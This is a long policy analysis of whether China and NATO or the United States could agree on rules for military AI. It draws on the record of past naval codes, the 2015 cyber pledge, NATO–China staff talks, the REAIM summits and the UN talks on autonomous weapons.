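Xi wants the effort to speed up. On 30 July 2026 he told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The military displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and very large underwater drones at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which is good evidence that the vehicles exist but almost none about their software.

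Nobody outside China has a reliable figure for what it spends on military AI. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, may still be the most careful attempt to estimate it. It examined thousands of Chinese purchasing records from 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year, roughly comparable to American spending at the time. The estimate is six years old and leaves out secret purchases.

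China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a newer study by a Washington consultancy, which CBS News covered in December (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, 2026). The study doesn't separate out spending on AI. But sceptics who rely on a technological lead tend to overlook that a country can lead in AI models and still have fewer drones to put them in.

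The obstacles are fairly well known, because Chinese experts write about them. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read 59 Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and sensors, weak testing, and whether commanders could trust the systems' recommendations. Buying more computers won't solve the data problem. Chinese officers call the complacency of a force without combat experience "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) is a book-length assessment of whether the Chinese military is ready for battle. Corruption cases have also brought down two former defence ministers and a number of generals since 2023.

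These problems make China's interest in agreements harder to interpret. Officers who don't trust their own software have a real reason to want humans in charge of it, and they would lose little by promising to keep humans in charge. But they might want that promise only until the software improves.

### What the United States is building

American programmes and their failures are more public. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. By the deadline it had reportedly fielded hundreds. The Pentagon still asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget request, the first in which they had their own section.

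Since then it has mostly reorganised. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that a single manager for uncrewed systems be appointed, reporting directly to top leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. By 2 October the Army had its own autonomy command, meant to ensure that it "never enters a fair fight" (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*).

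Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on an internal memo of 30 November under which the larger command should reach its first operating capability by 1 October 2027, two months after the Chinese military's hundredth anniversary. The command will bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. The Pentagon planned to tell the services by 4 December how to set up careers in robotics, to consult Congress by the end of the year about the powers the command needs, and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. If Congress doesn't act in time, Hegseth is expected to delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. The command's mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones.

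Vincent describes the memo as being about speed, money and authority. A Chinese analyst would find little sign in it that the United States expects rules to limit these weapons, and would probably advise Beijing to plan as if they won't. American sceptics draw the same conclusion about China from Xi's speeches.

### Rules for ships and aircraft

Sceptics say the record supports them, and in part it does. On 22 April 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in the Chinese port of Qingdao. The code set out common signals for captains and actions they should avoid, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at one another. It was voluntary and did not cover coast guards or the armed fishing fleets that China uses in disputed waters. Later that year the United States and China signed their own memorandum on encounters at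 sea, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft.

Crews mostly used the code. American admirals regularly described their navy's meetings with Chinese warships as professional, which is decent evidence because they had no reason to flatter Beijing. But there were serious exceptions. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS *Decatur* near a reef that China occupies in the South China Sea. The US Navy's photographs show the ships almost touching. In June 2023 another Chinese warship cut across the bow of the USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait at about 150 yards, while a Canadian television crew on a nearby frigate filmed it.

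China's government didn't deny either encounter. It said the *Decatur* had entered Chinese waters without permission. After the second incident Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said foreign warships could avoid accidents by staying away. In both cases the Chinese captain seems to have been making a political point, which a code for *unplanned* encounters could not have prevented.

The rules for aircraft worked less well. In October 2023 the Pentagon released photographs and video of Chinese fighters flying dangerously close to American aircraft, and said it had counted more than 180 such incidents in two years, more than in the previous ten years. After Xi met President Biden that November, American officials reported that the number had dropped sharply. The rules had not changed, so Chinese pilots apparently flew more carefully because their leaders wanted better relations, and those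 leaders could presumably let the dangerous flying resume.

### The promise about trade secrets

In September 2015 Xi and President Obama each promised that their government would not carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Obama had leverage because US officials had signaled before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

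In June 2016 the security company FireEye, which saw many break-ins first-hand while repairing hacked networks, reported that intrusions by groups it suspected of being Chinese had fallen by about 90% in two years. The promise seemed at first to be working, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the military and American exposure of Chinese hackers had also contributed. US prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers by name in May 2014, shortly before the decline began.

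The improvement did not last. By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later US prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against dozens of companies. China denied the accusation, but several allied governments, including Britain's and Australia's, said they had reached the same conclusion as the prosecutors. The hacking had apparently moved from soldiers to more careful civilian spies. By then Trump had also begun a trade war, so the threat that had helped produce the promise no longer gave China a reason to keep it.

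Sceptics often cite another promise from the same visit. Standing beside Obama, Xi said China did not intend to militarise the islands it was building in the South China Sea. Within a few years, satellite photographs showed hangars and missile shelters on them. Chinese officials answered that the weapons were defensive and that American naval patrols had made them necessary.

### Talks and telephone lines

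On 5 August 2022, China's foreign ministry publicly cancelled three sets of military meetings with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. One was an annual consultation on safety at sea that dated from 1998, and it did not resume until April 2024. The US-Soviet naval meetings, by contrast, continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The balloon crisis came in the middle of this freeze. Both governments confirmed that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call on 4 February 2023. China's defence ministry said that it had refused because shooting down what it called a civilian airship had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. An American officer would say that hotlines are meant for times when the atmosphere is bad. Chinese leaders seem to treat a call more like a favour that they can withhold to show displeasure. *China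 Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that the American and Chinese defence ministers did not meet face to face until 31 May 2024, 18 months after their last meeting.

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, keeping a promise Biden and Xi had made the previous November. Before the talks, a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command would be a priority. The delegations compared their approaches to AI safety, according to the White House summary that Liang and Kuramitsu quote. The Americans complained about Chinese "misuse" of AI, and the Chinese about chip controls. No second round followed before Biden left office. The two presidents did agree in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Geneva talks may have helped them reach that agreement.

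China gave even less of an answer to the American proposals on nuclear risk. In November 2023 US officials suggested that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and avoid dangerous encounters in space. Six months later Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms-control official, told a Senate committee that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined another meeting. In July 2024 China suspended the arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

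This is the sceptics' best evidence, since missile notifications are easy to give and China evidently understands their value, having exchanged them with Russia under a 2009 agreement. But Washington had also not answered a Chinese proposal that nuclear powers promise not to use the weapons first. Liang and Kuramitsu report that when a senator asked Jenkins about the proposal, she said other agencies would have to consider it. Each government was asking for the promise that would constrain the other more. And in September 2024, when China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific for the first time in decades, it gave the Pentagon some advance notice, though no agreement required it.

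### American promises, as Beijing sees them

Chinese officials have their own complaints about the United States. In a joint communiqué in August 1982, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually, but it is still selling arms to Taiwan more than forty years later. American officials reply that President Reagan made the reduction depend on China's commitment to a peaceful solution, but he set out that condition in an internal memo that stayed secret until 2019.

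In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government explained that its planners had used an outdated map, and President Clinton apologised. Many Chinese people still don't believe that explanation. If an American drone ever accidentally hits a Chinese frigate, the officials in Beijing who hear the US account will remember the explanation given in 1999.

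American commitments can also change with elections. China was a party to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Activity under the Political Declaration on military AI died down within a year of a change of president. On cyber theft, Chinese officials point to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which showed that American spies had broken into the networks of the Chinese company Huawei. This was not commercial theft as the 2015 promise on cyber theft defined it, but Beijing has never readily accepted a distinction that permits the kind of spying the United States does best.

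Some of these complaints are self-serving, but together they weaken the idea that American promises are reliable and Chinese ones are not. The United States usually breaks its promises in public, after an argument, which is better for everyone who has to plan around it, but the promises are still broken.

### Which promises lasted

No government ever renounced the 2014 code, even in the worst months of 2022 and 2023. Captains could follow it without asking their governments for permission, it protected their own crews, and a ship that broke it risked being filmed. The promise about trade secrets was backed by a threat and worked well for perhaps two years. The meetings and telephone lines broke down whenever relations did, because cancelling them is an easy way for Beijing to protest about Taiwan. Given this record, the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 looks like something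 China would switch off in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

A rule that autonomous vessels stop after a collision would be more like the code, because each side's crews could see whether the other side was following it. A promise that a human will approve every major attack is more like the promise about trade secrets, and so far it has no inspectors or threat of sanctions behind it. The sceptics are right that nobody should stake a fleet on such a promise, which is a reason to keep a defence in case it fails. It is a poor reason to reject the code, which required neither navy to give up anything it needed.

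## Whether NATO can be China's negotiating partner

Individual navies adopted the 2014 code, and two presidents made the promise about trade secrets. Under Stoltenberg's offer, China's partner would instead have been NATO, whose members control nearly all of the alliance's weapons. The two sides already had some experience of dealing with each other. Their officials have been meeting since 2002, and their warships have worked together against pirates.

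### Nine rounds of military talks

In 2002, three years after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, NATO's Secretary General received the Chinese ambassador at the alliance's headquarters for the first time. From 2008, NATO and Chinese ships supported each other's anti-piracy operations in the Gulf of Aden and had access to the same maritime information system. Chinese diplomats and officers also attended some of NATO's arms-control conferences between 2010 and 2014, the series at which Stoltenberg later made his offer. *NATO–China Relations*, a report written in late 2021 by the Center for Strategic Decision Research in California and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies in Beijing, gives this chronology. Cooperation against piracy was easy because both sides wanted the shipping lanes open and neither had to limit its own forces.

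The most regular contact is the military staff talks, though accounts differ on when they began. According to NATO (2023), Lieutenant General Francesco Diella, whose division hosted the seventh round, said they had taken place annually since 2010. CSDR and CIISS write that generals from the two sides agreed in 2012 to set up annual talks. Some informal meetings may have come first.

The talks have not been annual. The ninth round took place on 24 March 2026, so even counting from 2010 the two sides have met about once every two years. The pandemic explains one of the gaps. Bermingham's *Chinese military set for EU and Nato talks* notes another two-year gap just before the ninth round, which neither side seems to have explained.

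In Brussels in February 2023, the delegations discussed the war in Ukraine, maritime security, NATO's new strategy and China's military modernisation. At the next round, in Beijing in March 2024, they discussed Ukraine and maritime security again, along with unspecified "issues of common concern", according to NATO (2024). The ninth round, in Brussels, covered NATO's role, the modernisation of China's armed forces, the international situation and "arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation issues", NATO (2026) reported. AI does not appear in any of the three summaries.

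The delegations may still have discussed military AI, even though NATO didn't list it as a subject. Stoltenberg said in 2023 that it already came up in NATO's contacts with China, and it would be odd to discuss China's military modernisation without it, because "intelligentization" is a large part of that modernisation. But if the delegations had been working on rules for AI, NATO would probably have listed the subject, as it listed arms control.

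Who led each side also matters. Major General Eray Üngüder of NATO's International Military Staff led the alliance's side. The staff serves the allies' military representatives and can't commit any government. Major General Guo Hongtao, deputy head of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation, led the other side. In China, arms control belongs mainly to the foreign ministry. Guo's office handles military diplomacy, which the Chinese armed forces use to support foreign policy, build good relations and help their own modernisation, according to *From Pandemic to Purges* (Saunders and King, 2026).

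Guo also co-chaired China's security consultations with the European Union on the same day. Those talks covered non-proliferation, disarmament and space, according to the EEAS's *Security and Defence* (2026), and the public account again doesn't mention AI. The Chinese defence ministry gave no agenda for the NATO meeting but described it as one of several "institutional dialogues" on a week-long trip that also included Switzerland, according to Xinhua's *China's defense ministry sends delegation to Europe for institutional dialogues* (2026).

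Civilian contacts have been more senior but less regular. Rose Gottemoeller, then NATO's deputy secretary general and a former American nuclear negotiator, went to Beijing in October 2018 for the Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference. Stoltenberg spoke to China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, by video in September 2021, and told the 2023 conference that he had met the foreign minister again some months earlier. NATO still describes these contacts as regular, but its summary of the ninth round doesn't list the topics they cover.

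### What the retired officials wanted to discuss

CSDR and CIISS produced a more ambitious agenda than either government has. They brought together retired Chinese officers led by Major General Gong Xianfu and former NATO officials, including Jamie Shea, who had worked on emerging security challenges at the alliance. The group met online for about a year and chose five subjects for a regular dialogue: maritime security, climate change, regional security, counterterrorism, and military transparency and risk reduction.

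The experts discussed AI under risk reduction, writing that its use in future military operations was one of many areas that "still await discussion and regulation". They wanted NATO and China to work towards norms and rules, "and eventually binding multilateral agreements". They also thought the two sides should go beyond hotlines and compare their military doctrines. Their call for binding agreements went further than Stoltenberg's offer, which came about eighteen months later.

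Retired officers at an institute close to the Chinese military are unlikely to sign something their former colleagues would find outrageous, so the report is reasonable evidence that talking to NATO about AI was not taboo in Beijing in 2021. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because it predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the "joint roadmap" the experts proposed does not appear to have followed.

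The NATO experts said that China observes international norms selectively. The Chinese experts said that the United States dominates NATO, that the European members are divided, and that Washington criticises China for developing weapons, such as battlefield robots, that the United States is building too. If Chinese officials also believe that Washington makes NATO's decisions, they have little reason to negotiate with the other members.

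### The response to the 2023 offer

No direct reply from the Chinese government to Stoltenberg's offer appears to be public. Reporters didn't ask for one at the foreign ministry's next three daily briefings, according to its transcripts for 20 April, 21 April and 19 April (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin’s Regular Press Conference on April 19, 2023*, 2023). On 21 April a Bloomberg reporter asked about AI, but in connection with American plans to limit investment in China. Wang Wenbin, the spokesman, called such measures "sci-tech bullying".

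This silence is poor evidence that Beijing rejected the idea. Spokesmen mostly answer what reporters ask, and Stoltenberg had not given China a text to accept or refuse. A Chinese official may have replied in private, through the staff contacts Stoltenberg mentioned.

Still, the offer was badly timed. Four days earlier, Tan Kefei of China's defence ministry had said that China "stands strongly against NATO's interference into Asia-Pacific affairs", according to TASS's *China opposes NATO meddling in Asia-Pacific* (2023). Any Chinese official who wanted to welcome the offer would have had to explain why NATO was a suitable partner.

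*China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023) reports that when the defence ministry did speak about military AI that November, its spokesman, Senior Colonel Wu Qian, repeated Xi's call for prudence from a month earlier. Wu was explaining China's own policy, not answering NATO.

The press took more interest in the offer, though reports differed on what the main news was. The Japan Times (2023) reported that NATO wanted a deal on AI. The German agency dpa led with Stoltenberg's call for China to take part in arms control, then turned to China's nuclear arsenal (Nikolik, 2023). Much of the speech was about nuclear weapons, so dpa's emphasis was probably closer to Stoltenberg's own.

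Analysts' reactions are hard to find in Europe, the United States or China, understandably, since there was only one sentence to analyse. Analysts who wrote about NATO and China that year were often more interested in the contest between them. Shetler-Jones (2023), a British researcher writing for the United States Institute of Peace, described an "adversarial shift" in what China says about NATO. He urged the alliance to invest in tracking and countering those narratives, which is different from drafting rules together.

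NATO has not clearly repeated the offer or withdrawn it. The public version of its 2024 AI strategy left it out. In 2023 Stoltenberg said NATO itself was ready to engage China. But when the allies asked China to be more open about nuclear weapons in April 2026, they urged Beijing and Moscow to work with the United States, as Gray (2026) reported for Reuters.

### What NATO and China say about each other

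The Strategic Concept, NATO's main statement of strategy, mentioned China for the first time in 2022. The allies wrote that China's "stated ambitions and coercive policies" challenged their interests, security and values, but that they remained open to constructive engagement. NATO officers repeated this to the Chinese delegation in February 2023. Stoltenberg relied on the same document when he said that China was not an adversary.

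The criticism became harsher at the Washington summit in July 2024, when allied leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war against Ukraine, citing its support for Russia's defence industry. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied that blaming China is "unreasonable and has sinister motives", and told NATO not to bring chaos to Asia, according to ABC News' *China tells NATO not to create chaos in Asia*.

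This dispute also affects talks on military AI. China Observers' *The NATO Summit and the Long Shadow of Beijing* (2026) summarises an investigation by *Der Spiegel*, *The Insider* and *Le Monde* into a secretive Russian–Chinese forum on military technology. According to leaked documents, Russia contributes its experience of the war while China supplies electronics and machinery. European intelligence services also reportedly believe that Chinese officers have visited the front as observers. If these reports are right, an Estonian official would want to know whether anything the alliance told China about how NATO's drones fail would reach Moscow, and nobody could assure them that it wouldn't. The United States faces the same risk when it talks to China but, unlike NATO, it doesn't need Estonia's consent to do so.

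China objects mostly to NATO's geographic reach. In July 2023 Wang Wenbin said that NATO called itself a regional organisation yet was breaking out of the area set by its own treaty and moving into the Asia-Pacific, according to Cao (2023). He has a point about the treaty, whose collective defence clause covers attacks in Europe, North America and the North Atlantic, but not Hawaii. NATO usually answers that security in the two regions is connected, and Chinese support for Russia's war makes that argument stronger than it was in 2021. The allies don't fully agree on how far NATO should involve itself in the Asia-Pacific. In 2023 France opposed a plan for a small NATO liaison office in Tokyo, and the alliance shelved it.

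Beijing also accuses NATO of hypocrisy. When the alliance asked China to be more open about its nuclear arsenal, Wang called the request "extremely hypocritical" from a group with more nuclear weapons than anyone else (Wang, 2023, *Military alliance urged to uphold peace*). Xinhua (2026) made the same charge, citing NATO's plans to invest more in nuclear sharing. China could easily say the same about AI. If NATO asked it for restraint, it could point to Maven, or to *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, in which NATO leaders announced in July 2026 that they were "adopting powerful AI models".

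That declaration does not name China, and neither did the one from The Hague a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO Summit with US participation recognises Russia as long-term threat* (2025). Istanbul Policy Center (2026) calls the latest omission controversial. It may be a result of the declaration's brevity rather than a conciliatory gesture toward China. The Ankara text has six clauses, while the Washington declaration of 2024 had nearly forty points, as Dublin City University's *Don’t Look Back in Ankara* (2026) notes, so most subjects disappeared, including arms control.

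Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who succeeded Stoltenberg in October 2024, has continued to speak out about China. In Japan in April 2025, he warned against being "naive" about its arms build-up, according to Euronews' *NATO cannot be 'naive' about China's arms build-up, says Rutte* (2025). Two months later, he said that China was expanding its forces "at breakneck speed" and would have 435 warships by 2030, according to NATO. He used the word "naive" again the day before the Ankara summit, after a Chinese submarine had fired a test missile into the Pacific, Choi reported in *Nato can't be 'naive' about China as it ramps up military might*.

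Rutte can speak on his own authority, but a NATO declaration needs the consent of 32 governments. A Chinese diplomat comparing his speeches with the declarations could reasonably wonder which represented NATO's position.

### What NATO would bring, and what it lacks

The best argument for NATO as China's negotiating partner is its many members. If China reached an understanding with the alliance about autonomous vessels, a single text could cover Britain, France, Turkey and Canada as well as the United States. Several European allies send warships to the South China Sea, and the military memorandum that the United States and China plan to sign would not cover them.

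NATO is also good at setting technical standards. It has published hundreds, on subjects from ammunition to data links, including one that sets out how one ally's control station can operate another's drone. A rule about AI would need similar detail, such as which radio signal marks a vessel as autonomous, and NATO committees have settled such questions for decades. Few other organisations have comparable experience, and the UN talks in Geneva mostly involve diplomats and lawyers.

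NATO itself owns very little that rules on military AI would restrict. It has a fleet of radar aircraft and five large surveillance drones, none of them armed. Armed drones belong to the allies, who write their own rules for using them. NATO could not order an ally to stop using one, even if it had reached an agreement with China. Its technical standards also apply to an ally only if that ally adopts them.

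NATO's need for consensus is an equally serious problem. If each of the 32 allies independently had a 98% chance of accepting a draft agreement with China, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 52% (0.98³²). At 95% each, it would be 19%. In practice, allies bargain and follow one another, so the true odds may well be better. But a government can also withhold consent for unrelated reasons. Sweden applied to join in May 2022 and had to wait until March 2024, largely because Turkey and then Hungary wanted other things first.

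The allies have trouble agreeing on how to deal with drones that enter their own airspace, and agreeing with China about drones would presumably take longer. *Nato-Chef Rutte warnt Russland scharf* (Enderli, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, as NATO foreign ministers met in Brussels, Rutte said the alliance still had no common position on how to deal with drones.

The United States may be the ally whose consent is hardest to get. It opposes international rules on AI, so it would probably block a formal NATO offer to negotiate them. It also does not need NATO to talk to China. *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that an American delegation planned to discuss nuclear weapons with Chinese counterparts in Geneva in February 2026. That September, the two governments agreed on their own AI dialogue. Direct talks give China the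 negotiating partner with the most advanced military AI and let it avoid treating NATO as a power in Asia.

### Negotiator, coordinator or adviser

NATO could still play a part without negotiating with China. A modest rule, such as requiring autonomous vessels to stop after any collision, can illustrate what the alliance could do.

As negotiator, NATO would get a mandate from all its members, bargain with Beijing and bring back a text for their approval. It did something similar in 1997, when Javier Solana, then Secretary General, negotiated the Founding Act with Russia's foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov. The act was a political commitment rather than a treaty, which is roughly the form that "rules of the road" would take. But Russia had a long border with Europe and wanted a say in what NATO did there. China has no such border, and it would be signing an agreement about encounters most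 likely to happen in waters where it says NATO doesn't belong. If a Turkish vessel failed to stop, Beijing would still have to complain to Ankara.

Coordination among allies has a better record. In the 1980s the United States negotiated with the Soviet Union over medium-range missiles in Europe, while allied officials met regularly in Brussels to discuss the American position. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987. Because the American missiles were based in allied countries, the five European hosts signed a separate agreement to let Soviet inspectors in. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to limit their tanks and aircraft in Europe. They negotiated as two groups, but each state signed for itself.

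To coordinate on the collision rule, Washington would consult its allies and then settle the text with Beijing, and the allies would adopt it for their own navies. China would get most of the benefit of dealing with 32 countries without having to recognise NATO as a party. This depends on Washington wanting to consult. In the 1980s it needed European governments to host its missiles, but it has no comparable need of them in its Treasury-led AI talks with China. European allies could coordinate among themselves instead, as many already do at the REAIM summits, but then the text would not cover the American navy, which meets Chinese ships most often.

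A technical role for NATO would require the least from Beijing. NATO's specialists could define what "stop" means for a vessel drifting in a current, how quickly it must stop, and how a navy should test that it will. If NATO published these standards, China could copy them, much as it promised to observe the West's missile-export guidelines without joining the group that wrote them. It could also propose better standards at the UN. This approach would not require a signed agreement, but without any commitments, China could adopt the parts it liked and ignore the others.

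This is probably the most useful thing NATO could do for now, and it is within the alliance's power. But the allies would have to publish more, starting with their version of the American toolkit and the review board's certification standard.

If a Chinese or American government later wants a wider agreement, allies who have already settled the technical details will find it easier to join. Meanwhile, NATO could learn something about Beijing's interest by asking to put autonomous vessels on the agenda for the tenth round of staff talks, which would take place in 2028 at the usual pace.

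## Whether voluntary declarations or a treaty could bring in both sides

China and NATO's members could accept the same rules without an agreement between China and NATO. Governments on both sides already take part in two wider efforts. The REAIM summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started, ask countries to endorse voluntary texts on military AI. At the United Nations, most governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons. A summit can finish a text in two days, partly because the text isn't binding. The UN talks could produce law, but after 13 years the participants have only just agreed to draft a text.

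### Three summits

The first summit met in The Hague in February 2023, and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. The summit's Call to Action asked governments to use military AI in line with international law and to write national policies for it. The United States and China both endorsed it, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singapore research institute. Tan Jian, who spoke for China, told the summit that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI and should work through the UN. The Call to Action was general enough for China to endorse it without changing that position.

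The Blueprint for Action, presented in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific than the earlier text, and China did not endorse it. China's foreign ministry said afterwards that its delegation had explained China's principles and that Beijing remained open to working with others, but it did not say why China had withheld its endorsement. One possible reason is the Blueprint's sentence about keeping humans in control of decisions on using nuclear weapons. If so, Beijing probably didn't object to the idea itself, because Xi agreed to almost the same thing with Biden in Lima that November.

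The third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, was the first to end without the support of either country.

| Summit | Text | Governments attending | Endorsements | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | at least 60 | more than 50 | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 90 | more than 60 | yes | no | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | no | no | no |

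The A Coruña text is the most practical of the three. The version REAIM published asks governments to keep audit trails, test systems for defined uses and consider appointing a senior official for responsible AI. It also suggests visits to one another's facilities and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Most of the demanding parts have an escape clause, such as "where feasible and consistent with national security". The text omits the Seoul document's sentence on nuclear weapons, which did not surprise RSIS because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

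Washington and Beijing therefore declined to endorse a text whose most sensitive sentence had already been removed. In a statement for China, Li Chijiang set out the usual principles and supported the UN's role, but gave no reason for not endorsing the text. In the clearest American statement from around that time, which was about a UN resolution, the United States objected to UN control of AI. That objection doesn't fully explain the US decision at A Coruña, since REAIM is not a UN body. Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter, offered explanations for both governments' decisions, but those were a commentator's guesses.

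Several delegates at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want restrictions but fear being the only ones to follow them. His explanation fits a limit on weapons better than it fits this declaration, because a country that endorsed the declaration and kept audit trails would fall only slightly behind one that didn't, if at all.

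Kenya is due to host a fourth summit in April 2027. In February, RSIS had thought it unclear whether there would be another.

### Votes in New York

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on the subject aren't binding, but the votes on them show which governments object.

The Assembly adopted the first resolution in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States voted in favour. A second resolution passed in December 2025 by 167 to 5, again with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in opposing it. China neither opposed it nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

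The second resolution only set up informal exchanges in Geneva, including a three-day meeting in 2026, and asked officials to write a factual summary, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Dutch delegate who introduced the draft acknowledged that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their policies, according to a UN transcript. The United States answered that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The exchanges had no power to control AI, so Washington was objecting to what they might lead to.

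The vote was also a small test of China's claim that it mainly objects to rules written by blocs. A NATO member had drafted the text with an American ally, but China did not oppose it once it was at the UN. This only weakly supports the claim, because agreeing to three days of talks required no concessions from China.

China was less cooperative about nuclear weapons. Another resolution in December 2025 demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state, including China, either voted against it or abstained. The demand went further than the sentence Xi and Biden agreed on in Lima, which covered only the decision to use the weapons. Software that filters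 radar data for a missile warning is part of a command system but doesn't decide anything, so a government could accept the Lima sentence while refusing to discuss that software.

### From expert talks to a drafting mandate

The UN's talks on autonomous weapons are older and closer to producing law. They take place in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). China submitted its principles to the treaty's members in 2021. The CCW's 128 members add rules on particular weapons through separate protocols and work by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

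The members held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS), which first met in 2017. By 2019 the experts had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that responsibility stays with people. In 2023 the members asked the group to write elements of a possible agreement by 2026, without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The group's Dutch chair collected these elements in a draft that diplomats called the "rolling text".

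American and Russian diplomats cut much of that draft on the last day of the group's September 2026 session, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Xinhua. They removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that a person review targets chosen by AI before an attack. Each delegation reportedly brought about ten lawyers, and the smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Xinhua has an obvious reason to publicise such a story, but *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet NV, gives the same account of the Post's reporting and says the Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen.

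Reliability is one of NATO's six principles, and the United States agreed to it in 2021. According to Xinhua, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also contains provisions similar to some that the diplomats removed, though Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The United States may have changed its position on these requirements, or it may accept them in its own policy, which it can rewrite, but not in a text that could become law.

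Most governments wanted to go further. On 29 October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to begin negotiating an agreement on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. A year earlier the same committee had passed a milder resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

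The CCW's members met for their review conference on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted them to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed two years, with 15 days of talks in each. The United States and Russia supported neither proposal. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States favoured voluntary, non-binding norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

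*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account is probably unsympathetic to both powers. On Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what that meant. The majority then gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, the draft required the experts to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the other phrase was gone.

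The conference ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write their text. Governments will decide whether it should be binding only after it is written, and any of them can refuse.

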